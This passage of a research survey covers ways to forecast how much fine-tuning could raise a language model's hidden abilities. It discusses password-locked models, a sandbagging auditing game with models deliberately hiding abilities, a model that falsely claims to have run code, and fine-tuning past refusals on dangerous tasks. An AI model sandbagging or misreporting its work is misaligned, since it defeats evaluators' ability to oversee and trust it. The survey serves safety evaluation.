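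Some researchers hope to improve forecasts by testing component skills separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring both how often a model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step on its own. A model that fails on complete solutions but can do every step might need only a little more training to succeed. In Qu's experiments with three small models, though, reinforcement learning failed even when a model had mastered the steps if it never produced a complete solution. It succeeded after the model had seen a modest number of examples that combined the steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the same with chains of algebra problems.

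An adversary can supply that push. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model limited help from a teacher on problems at the edge of its ability. With this help, reinforcement learning raised pass@256 more consistently than without it. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can also add new abilities. Their upper bound therefore doesn't apply to anyone who has good demonstrations, and for dangerous tasks, the adversaries to worry about often have them.

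Researchers also disagree about whether pass@k measures ability at all. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that trained models stay ahead when the reasoning must also be correct. Yue and colleagues had checked for faulty reasoning by hand on the hardest school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On competition problems, they checked only six clear cases, and five had a sound solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that a single success in hundreds of attempts gives no information about reliability, and proposes counting only problems that a model solves with some minimum frequency.

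For a safety forecast, a high pass@k on a task with hard-to-guess answers is good evidence that training could bring out much more ability than the model usually shows. A low pass@k is much weaker evidence that training would fail, because training might still succeed if it started with easier problems or a few demonstrations.

### Biological, chemical, cyber and autonomy tasks

No published study appears to have tested a representation-based score on dangerous biological, chemical or cyber tasks, or on the long independent work that evaluators call autonomy. The closest representation-based test is the SAE study, which used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that includes biology, chemistry and computer science. But these are ordinary exam questions, and the study forecast how much training on something else would change the answers. *MobileLLM-R2* and *AuXSpec* cover tasks closer to cyber and autonomy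 work, but both assess models by their output.

The missing evidence matters because many models refuse to help with dangerous tasks, a difference from the tested tasks that could affect a forecast. A model that refuses every question about pathogens has a pass@k of zero at any $k$, even if a little fine-tuning would get it to answer correctly. Few-shot prompts may also fail to get past the refusals. A measurement of representations could have an advantage over the behavioural baselines here, since the representations may still contain the relevant knowledge. But nobody has shown that a score can estimate how much a model would gain once the refusals were gone. The worked examples in the SAE method could also mislead if the features they change most are the ones involved in refusing.

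Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A forecast would then have to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it. The 50 versions in Zeng and colleagues' study differed in their training data, but they were all trained on the same broad kinds of text, and the tasks were everyday questions. None of the models in the forecasting studies has more than 12 billion weights, while models that pose serious risks are likely to be much larger. No one has checked whether a relationship found at one size holds at another.

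A first test could avoid hazardous material by using security exercises in which a program has to find a hidden string in a vulnerable system. These exercises come with automatic grading, and the answers are practically impossible to guess. Researchers could take a dozen open models of similar size, record their few-shot results, pass@k and SAE scores on several types of exercise, and then train each model on each type. The SAE score would have to predict the gain on new exercises of the same type better than pass@k does.

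## Forecasts from a small amount of fine-tuning

A small amount of fine-tuning might distinguish a model that refuses every question about pathogens from one that knows nothing about them, although both have a pass@k of zero. The model that refuses could start answering correctly within a few steps. Several forecasting methods rely on this idea. They no longer make the forecast before any fine-tuning has happened, but they let the evaluator see the start of the process she wants to forecast.

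*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with a billion weights on general text, then on music data, then on general instructions. For some of the models, the first stage also included music data. The two groups performed about equally well before the last stage but differed substantially after it. The ranking of the training methods appeared within the first 6 per cent of the last stage and stayed the same to the end. A test before that stage would therefore have missed the difference, but a short run of it would probably have been enough to find it.

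### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability already in the weights or teach one that was missing. The elicitation gap includes gains from both, but the distinction affects who could close it. Someone with a few examples and a single graphics card may be able to elicit an ability, while teaching one usually takes far more data and compute.

Eliciting an ability can take very few examples, because they may only have to show the model which ability the task calls for. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely interpretations of an unfamiliar prompt, each leading to a different answer. One worked example rules out all but one of them. That example supplies 10 bits of information, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and is all the model needs. If none of the interpretations is right, the model has to build a new one, which takes many more examples.

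Eliciting an ability through fine-tuning differs from teaching one in how much the model has to learn. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from the starting and final scores, because the starting score may be zero in both cases and a taught ability can end up as good as an elicited one.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues propose a way to measure this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure starts from the loss on a single example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is also the length of the shortest code that conveys the answer to someone who has the model's predictions. With natural logarithms, the length is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

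Suppose Alice has $n$ questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. They both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical, and then she sends the second answer. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses, each taken before the model learns from that example. Once training is over, a new answer from the same source would still cost the final test loss, so $n$ new answers would cost $n$ times that. Excess description length (EDL) is the difference:

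$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after $i-1$ examples, and $\theta^*$ for the weights at the end of training. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, even if training continues for several more.

Suppose a model's losses on four examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 nats, and its final test loss is 0.2. The losses add up to 3.0, and four times 0.2 is 0.8, so EDL is 2.2 nats, or about 3.2 bits. The first example contributes 1.8 of the 2.2 nats, and this case looks like elicitation. Another model trains on a thousand examples with an average loss of 1.2 nats and ends with a test loss of 0.4. Its EDL is 1,200 minus 400, which is 800 nats, or about 1,150 bits, and this case looks like teaching.

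EDL per example is the average amount by which the loss during training exceeded the final loss, so it doesn't measure how much the model improved. In the four-example case, the loss fell by 1.8 nats, from 2.0 to 0.2, but EDL per example is only 0.55. A model that improves a lot very quickly has a low EDL, so a low EDL together with a large improvement suggests elicitation.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average if three conditions hold. The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the test examples must be an independent sample from the same distribution, and no training step may, on average, raise the model's expected loss on that distribution. A learning rate that is too high, or too many passes over a small dataset, can break the last condition. Even when all three hold, a single run can have a slightly negative EDL because the test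 set is finite.

A footnote in the paper defines "information" as improved prediction under a particular training algorithm, "not semantic or representation-level information". EDL therefore doesn't measure a model's representations. An evaluator can't compute it from a frozen model, and its value for the same model and data would change with the learning rate. It also requires the final test loss, so it describes a training run that has already finished. To use it in a forecast, an evaluator would have to compute it for small runs and extrapolate.

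### How EDL changes with more data

The most useful pattern is how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When a model already has an ability, more data adds almost nothing to its total EDL, so EDL per example falls. If the model from the four-example case trained on a thousand examples and its loss stayed at 0.2, its total EDL would still be 2.2 nats, which is 0.002 per example instead of 0.55.

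With teaching, by contrast, EDL per example can rise as examples are added, because each new example helps the model generalise from the earlier ones. Ten examples might achieve nothing, with an average loss of 2.0 nats and a final test loss that is also 2.0, so EDL is zero. With 100 examples, the average loss might be 1.9 and the final test loss 1.6, which gives 0.3 nats per example. With a thousand, as in the case above, EDL is 0.8 nats per example.

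Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a version of the coupon collector's problem. If a task needs 20 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes 72 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, the model fails on any concept the examples haven't covered.

They report that the two patterns held for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. To test the cause directly, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, in a different notation. The pattern then changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. When they randomly shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that a few bits from a single example can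 often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

The early part of a run can be misleading, though, because models usually learn the format of the answers first, which is easy and applies to every example. This can make EDL per example fall at first even on a task that needs teaching, so a short run would look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or putting all the answers in one format.

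For a safety forecast, zero EDL after ten examples is the more worrying result, because a task the model could learn from a thousand examples and a task it could never learn would both give zero. A small run can therefore show that an ability is easy to bring out, but it can't show that a larger run would fail to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the growth of EDL could predict the highest performance a model can reach, and their theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

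EDL does help evaluators predict whether a lightweight method such as LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues find that performance suffers once a model has to store more than a certain number of bits per trainable parameter (a weight that training may change). The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. By these figures, the 3.2 bits in the four-example case would need 32 to 320 trainable parameters, and the 1,150 bits in the thousand-example case would need at most about 1,150. An evaluator who has tested a model only with a small LoRA could use these limits to check whether the LoRA's size held the score down, but she would need to know whether the task involves eliciting or teaching to choose the right limit.

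### How few parameters are enough

Donoway, Joren and colleagues had earlier measured elicitation by counting the parameters trained, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained only a random selection of a model's parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. In a model with eight billion parameters, 10,000 is one in every 800,000.

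The share recovered followed a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The team needed the fully fine-tuned score to draw this curve, because the share recovered is calculated from that score. An evaluator trying to predict the score by training only 10, 100 and 1,000 parameters would also have to estimate the height at which the curve levels off from those few points. Training so few parameters also saves less time than it seems to, because each step still runs the whole model forwards and sends gradients back through it.

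*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from reinforcement learning. The method trains a handful of numbers, each scaling a fixed random adjustment to the model's weight matrices. With 13 such numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as its exact wording, which training pushes the model to store along with the method. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of that information is relevant to the task.

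The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so training can add at most 208 bits of information to the model. That is far too little to contain a method for solving maths problems, which is strong evidence that the model already had one. But some of the 15-point gain may come from the test conditions. In another setup that Morris and colleagues report, the same model starts at 88 per cent, and training 13 numbers raises its score only to 92. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six maths tests, the score rose from 40 to 50 per cent with 13 numbers and to 55 with full training. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

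These small changes to the model took substantial training runs. In each run on the school maths problems, the model made about 90,000 attempts, and Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each. An adversary would still need the problems, a grader and some skill.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this idea to audit models for unwanted behaviours. They train a model on examples of a behaviour but update only a fraction of the parameters, usually for 100 steps. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5 per cent of the LoRA parameters brought this behaviour to 64 per cent of the level reached by training all of them. The figure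 was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had failed to find in this model.

The method separates behaviours only when an intermediate fraction of the parameters is trained, because the model learns nothing with too few and everything with all of them. In one experiment Gemma3-27b-it needed 15 to 25 per cent to show the emotional distress it was known for, but in another 5 per cent was enough. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. They also studied tendencies rather than abilities, since any of these models could have written an angry reply. Their results support the idea that restricted training responds to what is already in a model, but don't show how large an elicitation gap is.

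### Few examples, and models of different sizes

If larger models have more latent abilities, the same small fine-tuning run should help them more. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-weight version recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance that developers usually get from expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions improved only slightly or got worse.

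To test whether a larger model absorbs more from 29 examples simply because it has more trainable parameters, the researchers trained the 32-billion-weight model with a rank-1 LoRA, which had 0.03 per cent as many trainable parameters. The model still improved substantially.

The smaller models' loss on held-out solutions did fall. They became better at predicting what a good solution looks like but no better at finding the right answer. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on loss, including EDL, because loss can fall while the score an evaluator cares about stays the same or drops.

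The 7-billion-weight model did have something to elicit. Morris and colleagues raised the same model's score by 10 points by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on about 8,500 maths problems. The method and the amount of data both differed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Either way, someone who had tried only the 29 solutions would have greatly underestimated the gap.

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, report that small models failed to improve with reinforcement learning too. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights for less than a day on one graphics card. LoRAs of rank 8 consistently failed to bring out reasoning, even though they change far more than 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues likewise found that larger models need smaller updates to get most of the benefit. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a training run long enough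 for one model is long enough for a smaller one. And a developer who tests a small model to learn about a larger version may miss an ability that a few dozen examples would bring out in the larger one.

### Extrapolating from smaller training sets

Another approach is to fine-tune on a few small subsets of the data and extend the trend. In pretraining, loss falls smoothly as a power of the amount of data, which makes a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that fine-tuning often starts with a flatter stretch, which they call the pre-power phase. They fit both parts with one formula:

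$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D_l+D^{\beta}}+E$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E$ is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited data. $B$ and $\beta$ set the height and steepness of the curve. The new term, $D_l$, is the pre-learned data size, which represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. While $D^\beta$ is small compared with $D_l$, extra examples reduce the loss only slightly.

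For example, with $B=100$, $D_l=50$, $\beta=0.5$ and $E=1$, the loss is 2.56 after 200 examples and 2.43 after 400. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic scales predicts a loss of 1.87 after 12,800 examples, but the formula gives 1.61, so extrapolating from small runs this way underestimates how much fine-tuning will help. The two terms in the denominator are equal at 2,500 examples, so in this case the model's pretraining was equivalent to about 2,500 fine-tuning examples.

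Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models of 0.1 to 7 billion weights on three tasks, with up to 1.6 million examples. Their formula fitted the curves with about a fifth of the error of the older power law, but they use a simpler method to forecast. They fine-tune on the largest subset their compute budget allows, then on repeatedly halved subsets, and fit a line through the results. They stop when a new point falls clearly off the line, which suggests that it belongs to the flat phase. Then they extend the line to the size of the full dataset.

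The table gives the Pearson correlation between the forecasts and the models' final results. The alternative to extrapolating is to use each model's loss on the largest subset as the forecast.

| Task | Line, 1/8 of the data | Subset loss, 1/8 | Line, 1/512 of the data | Subset loss, 1/512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed instructions | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Translation | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
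| Summaries | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Extrapolation helps in every case, and it takes at most twice as much training as using the largest subset alone. Model size, which did well on the image benchmarks, had correlations of only −0.21, 0.36 and −0.24 here. But the forecasts get much worse with little data, especially on the mixed instructions, which are the hardest task. Lin and colleagues say the method works less well when all the points lie in the flat phase. Since harder tasks stay in that phase longer, the method would probably do worst on dangerous tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Even one 512th of 1.6 million is 3,200 examples, which is more than most evaluators would have for such a task.

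The formula includes a limit on performance, $E$, which is close to what an evaluator would want for setting an upper bound. But fitting the whole formula to small subsets gave worse forecasts than the straight line, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.66 at 1/512 of the data. The straight line gives no information about a limit, because it continues down towards zero loss. Also, $E$ would be a limit on loss for one training procedure, not on the score that a better procedure could reach.

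Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, replace the pre-learned data size with a quantity based on the neural tangent kernel, which the LEAD score also uses:

$$F(\Theta,t)=\lVert e^{-\eta\Theta t}(f_0(X)-y)\rVert^2$$

Here $\Theta$ is the kernel, $\eta$ the learning rate, $f_0(X)$ the model's initial outputs and $y$ the correct ones. $F$ is the squared error that should remain after $t$ steps. It is an odd substitute for the pre-learned data size, which should be large when a model already knows the task, because $F$ is large when the outputs are still far from correct. The researchers also fit $t$ to the data, so $F$ may work mainly as an adjustable number, much as $D_l$ does.

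LensLLM's correlations with the final results were 0.78, 0.83 and 0.86 on three datasets, compared with 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84 for Lin and colleagues' method. These differences are small for a test of only 14 models, the largest with 6.7 billion weights. The more useful result is that LensLLM reportedly used 77 to 88 per cent less compute than fine-tuning every model fully. Of these methods, it comes closest to combining internal measurements with a little training, but the results don't show that the internal measurements add much.

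### Using the first steps of a run

An evaluator can also start the actual run and stop early. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains for 100 steps and records ten features of the process, such as the initial loss, how fast it falls and how much the gradients vary. It adds 14 features of the dataset, including its size and how repetitive it is. A predictor made of decision trees fitted to earlier runs then forecasts the final score from these 24 features. On 370 new runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 95 per cent of the forecasts were within 3 points of the actual score.

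Unlike most of the methods so far, this one forecasts a score in the units of the test. It also did better than extending the early loss curve. But always guessing the average score would give a typical error equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so an error of 1.47 points is impressive only if the scores varied much more than that. The method also needs many other runs of the same model to build the predictor, and Luo and colleagues had more than 900. No evaluator will have 900 runs on designing pathogens, and it is an open question whether a predictor built on harmless tasks would work there.

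A simple formula can't replace that history, because runs differ too much. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) gives examples in which performance improves steadily with a good choice of data and settings and falls with a poor one.

Reinforcement learning may change a model more regularly than supervised fine-tuning does. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounts for 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning, and that the model moves along it almost in a straight line. Forecasts of its later position, made from early checkpoints, were off by less than 5 per cent on average. The researchers found neither pattern in supervised fine-tuning.

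Predicting where the weights will go is easier than predicting the score. In a test on a simple form of poker in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, full training reached a score of 65 per cent. Extrapolating from a checkpoint 40 per cent of the way through training gave a score of 59 per cent, but extrapolating from one 10 per cent of the way through gave only 12 per cent. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) needed the first 30 per cent of the steps to predict the rest of the curve on maths. Saving 60 or 70 per cent of a run is useful, but these forecasts still require a substantial amount of training.

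*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the model's outputs instead. It takes the logits at two checkpoints and continues the change between them in the same direction. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7 per cent on four maths and coding tests, while the model from the real run averaged 44.8 per cent. This slightly overestimates the real run's result, but it is more interesting to an evaluator than an exact match because it shows that the model could do better than it did after the real run.

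### Predicting what a larger model will do

Developers would also like to forecast abilities that no current model shows. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed using fine-tuning for this. On some tasks, models perform at chance level until their pretraining loss falls below a certain point, and then start to improve. Snell and colleagues describe this with a flat line followed by a slope:

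$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the slope, and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. (This $E$ has nothing to do with the one in the rectified scaling law.) Fine-tuning moves $E$ towards weaker models, and more data moves it further. They fit the movement with

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

and then set $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result is a forecast of how good a model must be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

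Suppose $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.7$. With five examples $E$ is 1.78, so a model with a pretraining loss of 1.9 still performs at chance. With a thousand examples $E$ is 2.05, and the same model does better than chance. One could also use the formula to estimate how much fine-tuning data a given model needs. This model would start to improve at about 55 examples. This use is closer to forecasting an elicitation gap, but Snell and colleagues designed and tested their method for larger models.

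They fitted the law on versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights and checked it on those with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true starting point on all four tasks. They then removed the best of the small checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The method could forecast ahead by a factor of 4.3 in pretraining compute on MMLU and 3.9 on school maths problems, but only 2.3 on judging grammar and 1.9 on commonsense questions. The forecasts failed with weaker checkpoints.

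An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models like Llama 2 would begin to solve hard programming problems. They predicted this would happen 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-weight version, or at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats is nearly a factor of three in model size. Nobody could check the forecast because no such model existed. For comparison, OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where the smaller models already did better than chance.

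A cruder forecast requires no fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 results to estimate the scores that the best models reach after post-training, for each amount of pretraining compute. If such models reach 60 per cent and a new model with the same compute scores 40, the new model may have room to gain 20 points. This forecast doesn't account for what the new model learned in pretraining, but it is a baseline that any method requiring dozens of training runs should beat.

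### Sudden jumps

All of these methods assume that the part of the curve an evaluator can see is related to the rest. Sudden jumps in performance break that assumption. Some researchers have argued that the jumps come from how people score the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1 to 36 per cent, although nothing abrupt happened inside the model. However, Snell and colleagues still found jumps on two tests when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which should change more gradually.

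Chance seems to be part of the explanation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that were identical except for the random seed, which sets their initial weights and the order of the data. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. Larger models were more likely to succeed. An apparent jump at a certain size can therefore be the result of a lucky seed in a particular series of models.

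*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same randomness in when abilities appear. Using ten versions of each of five small Pythia models, it shows that an ability can appear abruptly at an unpredictable point in pretraining. The overall loss falls smoothly throughout, so an evaluator who followed only the loss would have no warning. The jump happens when the model learns which earlier words to attend to for the task.

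Suppose that one run in five learns a task and scores 80 per cent, while the others score zero. The average is 16 per cent, which no single run would score. An evaluator who tried five runs would see only zeros about a third of the time. Both studies of randomness concern pretraining, so fine-tuning runs may not split in the same way. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have brought or only brings out an ability the model already has. If fine-tuning does speed up such a change, the outcome may depend on the seed too, and a few short runs could all miss the change.

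For tasks with many steps, an evaluator can partly get around the problem by scoring each step separately. In the 20-step example, she would see the rise from 80 to 95 per cent long before the model completed the whole task reliably. But she would have to know the steps in advance, and a fine-tuned model might use different ones.

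## Experiments in which the hidden or later capability is known

When a fine-tuning run fails to raise a score, the model may lack the ability, or the run may have been too short, badly set up or unlucky. A failed run therefore can't prove that a forecast of a large improvement was wrong. To get around this, researchers test forecasts on models whose abilities they already know, because they hid the ability themselves, saw it appear later in training, or controlled the training data.

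### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Experimenters can measure what the model can do by including the password, then measure how much of that ability fine-tuning restores without it. If a model scores 10 per cent without the password and 60 per cent with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50 per cent, fine-tuning has restored 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80 per cent.

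The locked models had about seven billion weights, and the locked tasks were writing code, explaining bugs, solving competition maths problems and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

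Poor demonstrations limited how much performance the models recovered, however many were used. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level. An evaluator who can write only mediocre demonstrations would therefore underestimate the gap. The subject of the demonstrations mattered less, as long as it was one of the locked subjects. Examples from one branch of maths restored performance on the others, and training could also restore abilities locked with different passwords. But examples from a subject outside the locked ones weren't very effective, so training on a safer ability may not bring out a dangerous one.

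Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the hidden ability on the code and bug tasks when the visible answers were good enough to start from. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject. Pass@k would presumably have forecast little gain for the locked maths model, yet a few good demonstrations restored nearly all of its hidden performance. A representation score that could forecast that gain would clearly be better than a forecast from the model's answers.

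A test of this would need a locked model and one with no hidden capability, both with the same visible score. Ideally both would come from the same base model, because otherwise an evaluator could guess from size alone which would improve more with fine-tuning. No published study appears to have computed transferability scores for such a pair.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, and another had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and entering a password confirmed that they had the hidden ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on security exercises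 in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string.

In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules made these probabilities more extreme, because to win, the auditors had to assign a probability of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to every honest one.

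The probes did better than the auditors. The auditors trained them on activations recorded while the models played honest or dishonest characters making true or false statements. On Cedar, the probes gave raised scores on many of the tests. The scores were lower when the password was present, even after controlling for whether each answer was right. This is good evidence that the probes were responding to the sandbagging, though an evaluator wouldn't have the password and so couldn't make the comparison.

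The probes failed on Oak, where their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. Some models' harmless writing habits also triggered the probes. Another honest model, Maple, looked suspicious compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger and more varied sample. The auditors had several conflicting signals and no way to check which was right, so they gave the probes little weight.

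In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test they tried, they trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose in line with how much it had been concealing, and ended above its scores with the password. The auditors now classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, while random guessing would average two and a half. They had no time to train Oak on the security exercises, and lowered its probability from 93 to 49 per cent. Maple also ended at 49 per cent, which counted as right for Maple and wrong for Oak.

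After the game, Taylor and colleagues ran the missing experiment and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on the security exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The password score is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and a forecast above it may still be right.

Honest models improved too. One demonstration raised the honest model Baobab's score by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also raised the score of a reference model, which the auditors knew to be honest, by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of these gains may be luck, because the auditors kept whichever pass over the demonstration gave the best test score, but either way a gain of 10 points was poor evidence of concealment.

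A forecast of elicitation gaps should still count those gains, rather than treat them as false alarms. An honest model that improves by 10 points after one example has a gap of at least 10 points for that budget, apart from any luck. A probe for deception would miss this gap because the model wasn't deceiving anyone. A method could therefore detect sandbagging very well and still forecast gaps poorly, since gaps have many other causes.

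A model can also score higher without becoming more able. Most models rose to nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses after one example because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

Two easier kinds of training were less useful. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagging model. Training on a test other than the one being evaluated helped with Cedar, which did worse on nearly everything, but not with selective sandbagging like Oak's. An evaluator who trains a model only on safe tasks would therefore probably miss a dangerous ability if it were the only one hidden.

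### Probes that read the answer first

If a model's representations contain an ability before the model can use it, they should predict what further training will bring. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested this on six small transformers, with 0.4 million to 151 million weights, as they learned eight simple tasks such as copying digits, adding and multiplying. Billa trained linear probes on the final layer to predict the right answer. A task counted as learned once the model's accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, the probes were 70 to 99 per cent accurate.

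But the probe was scored on individual characters and the model on whole answers. In the smallest model, the probe for adding two-digit numbers got 75 per cent of characters right, and the model itself got 43 per cent of sums right. If errors on different digits were independent, getting 75 per cent of digits right would mean getting 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers right. The probe may therefore have been little better than the model.

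The probes for parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones) are even less informative. The models spell out ODD or EVEN letter by letter, and only the first letter depends on the bits. A probe that guessed the first letter at random and always got the rest right, given the correct earlier letters in the input, would be right on 86 per cent of letters. The actual probes were right on 87 to 94 per cent. Billa warns that the probes can learn some of these mappings themselves, even from a model with random weights.

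Copying five digits is a better example. At the last checkpoint before it learned the task, the smallest model copied no strings correctly, while the probe got 81 per cent of characters right. If its errors were independent, the probe would get about a third of whole strings right. The model passed 50 per cent accuracy within the next 100 training steps, so this checkpoint doesn't show that a probe could give much warning.

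Billa's other measure, RankMe, needs no labels. It estimates how many dimensions the representations effectively use:

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of representations, which give its size along each direction. Two equal singular values give a RankMe of 2, and two that split 90 to 10 give 1.4. During training RankMe fell sharply, recovered, and only then did the models learn the hard tasks. Billa reports this order for every hard task that the models learned.

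RankMe fell within the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, though, while models typically took thousands of steps to learn the hard tasks. So almost any change early in training would come before the models learned those tasks. The size of the fall also couldn't predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

Billa then looked at a logical deduction task in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. A version with 2.8 billion weights went through the fall and recovery, and reached 50 per cent accuracy at the end of training. The version with 410 million weights went through a very similar fall, but its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and dropped back to 4. Since the measure behaved almost the same before the success and the failure, it couldn't forecast which was coming.

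### Filtered and unlearned models

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data or try to make the trained model forget it, which is called unlearning. Filtered and unlearned models can have similar scores but very different elicitation gaps.

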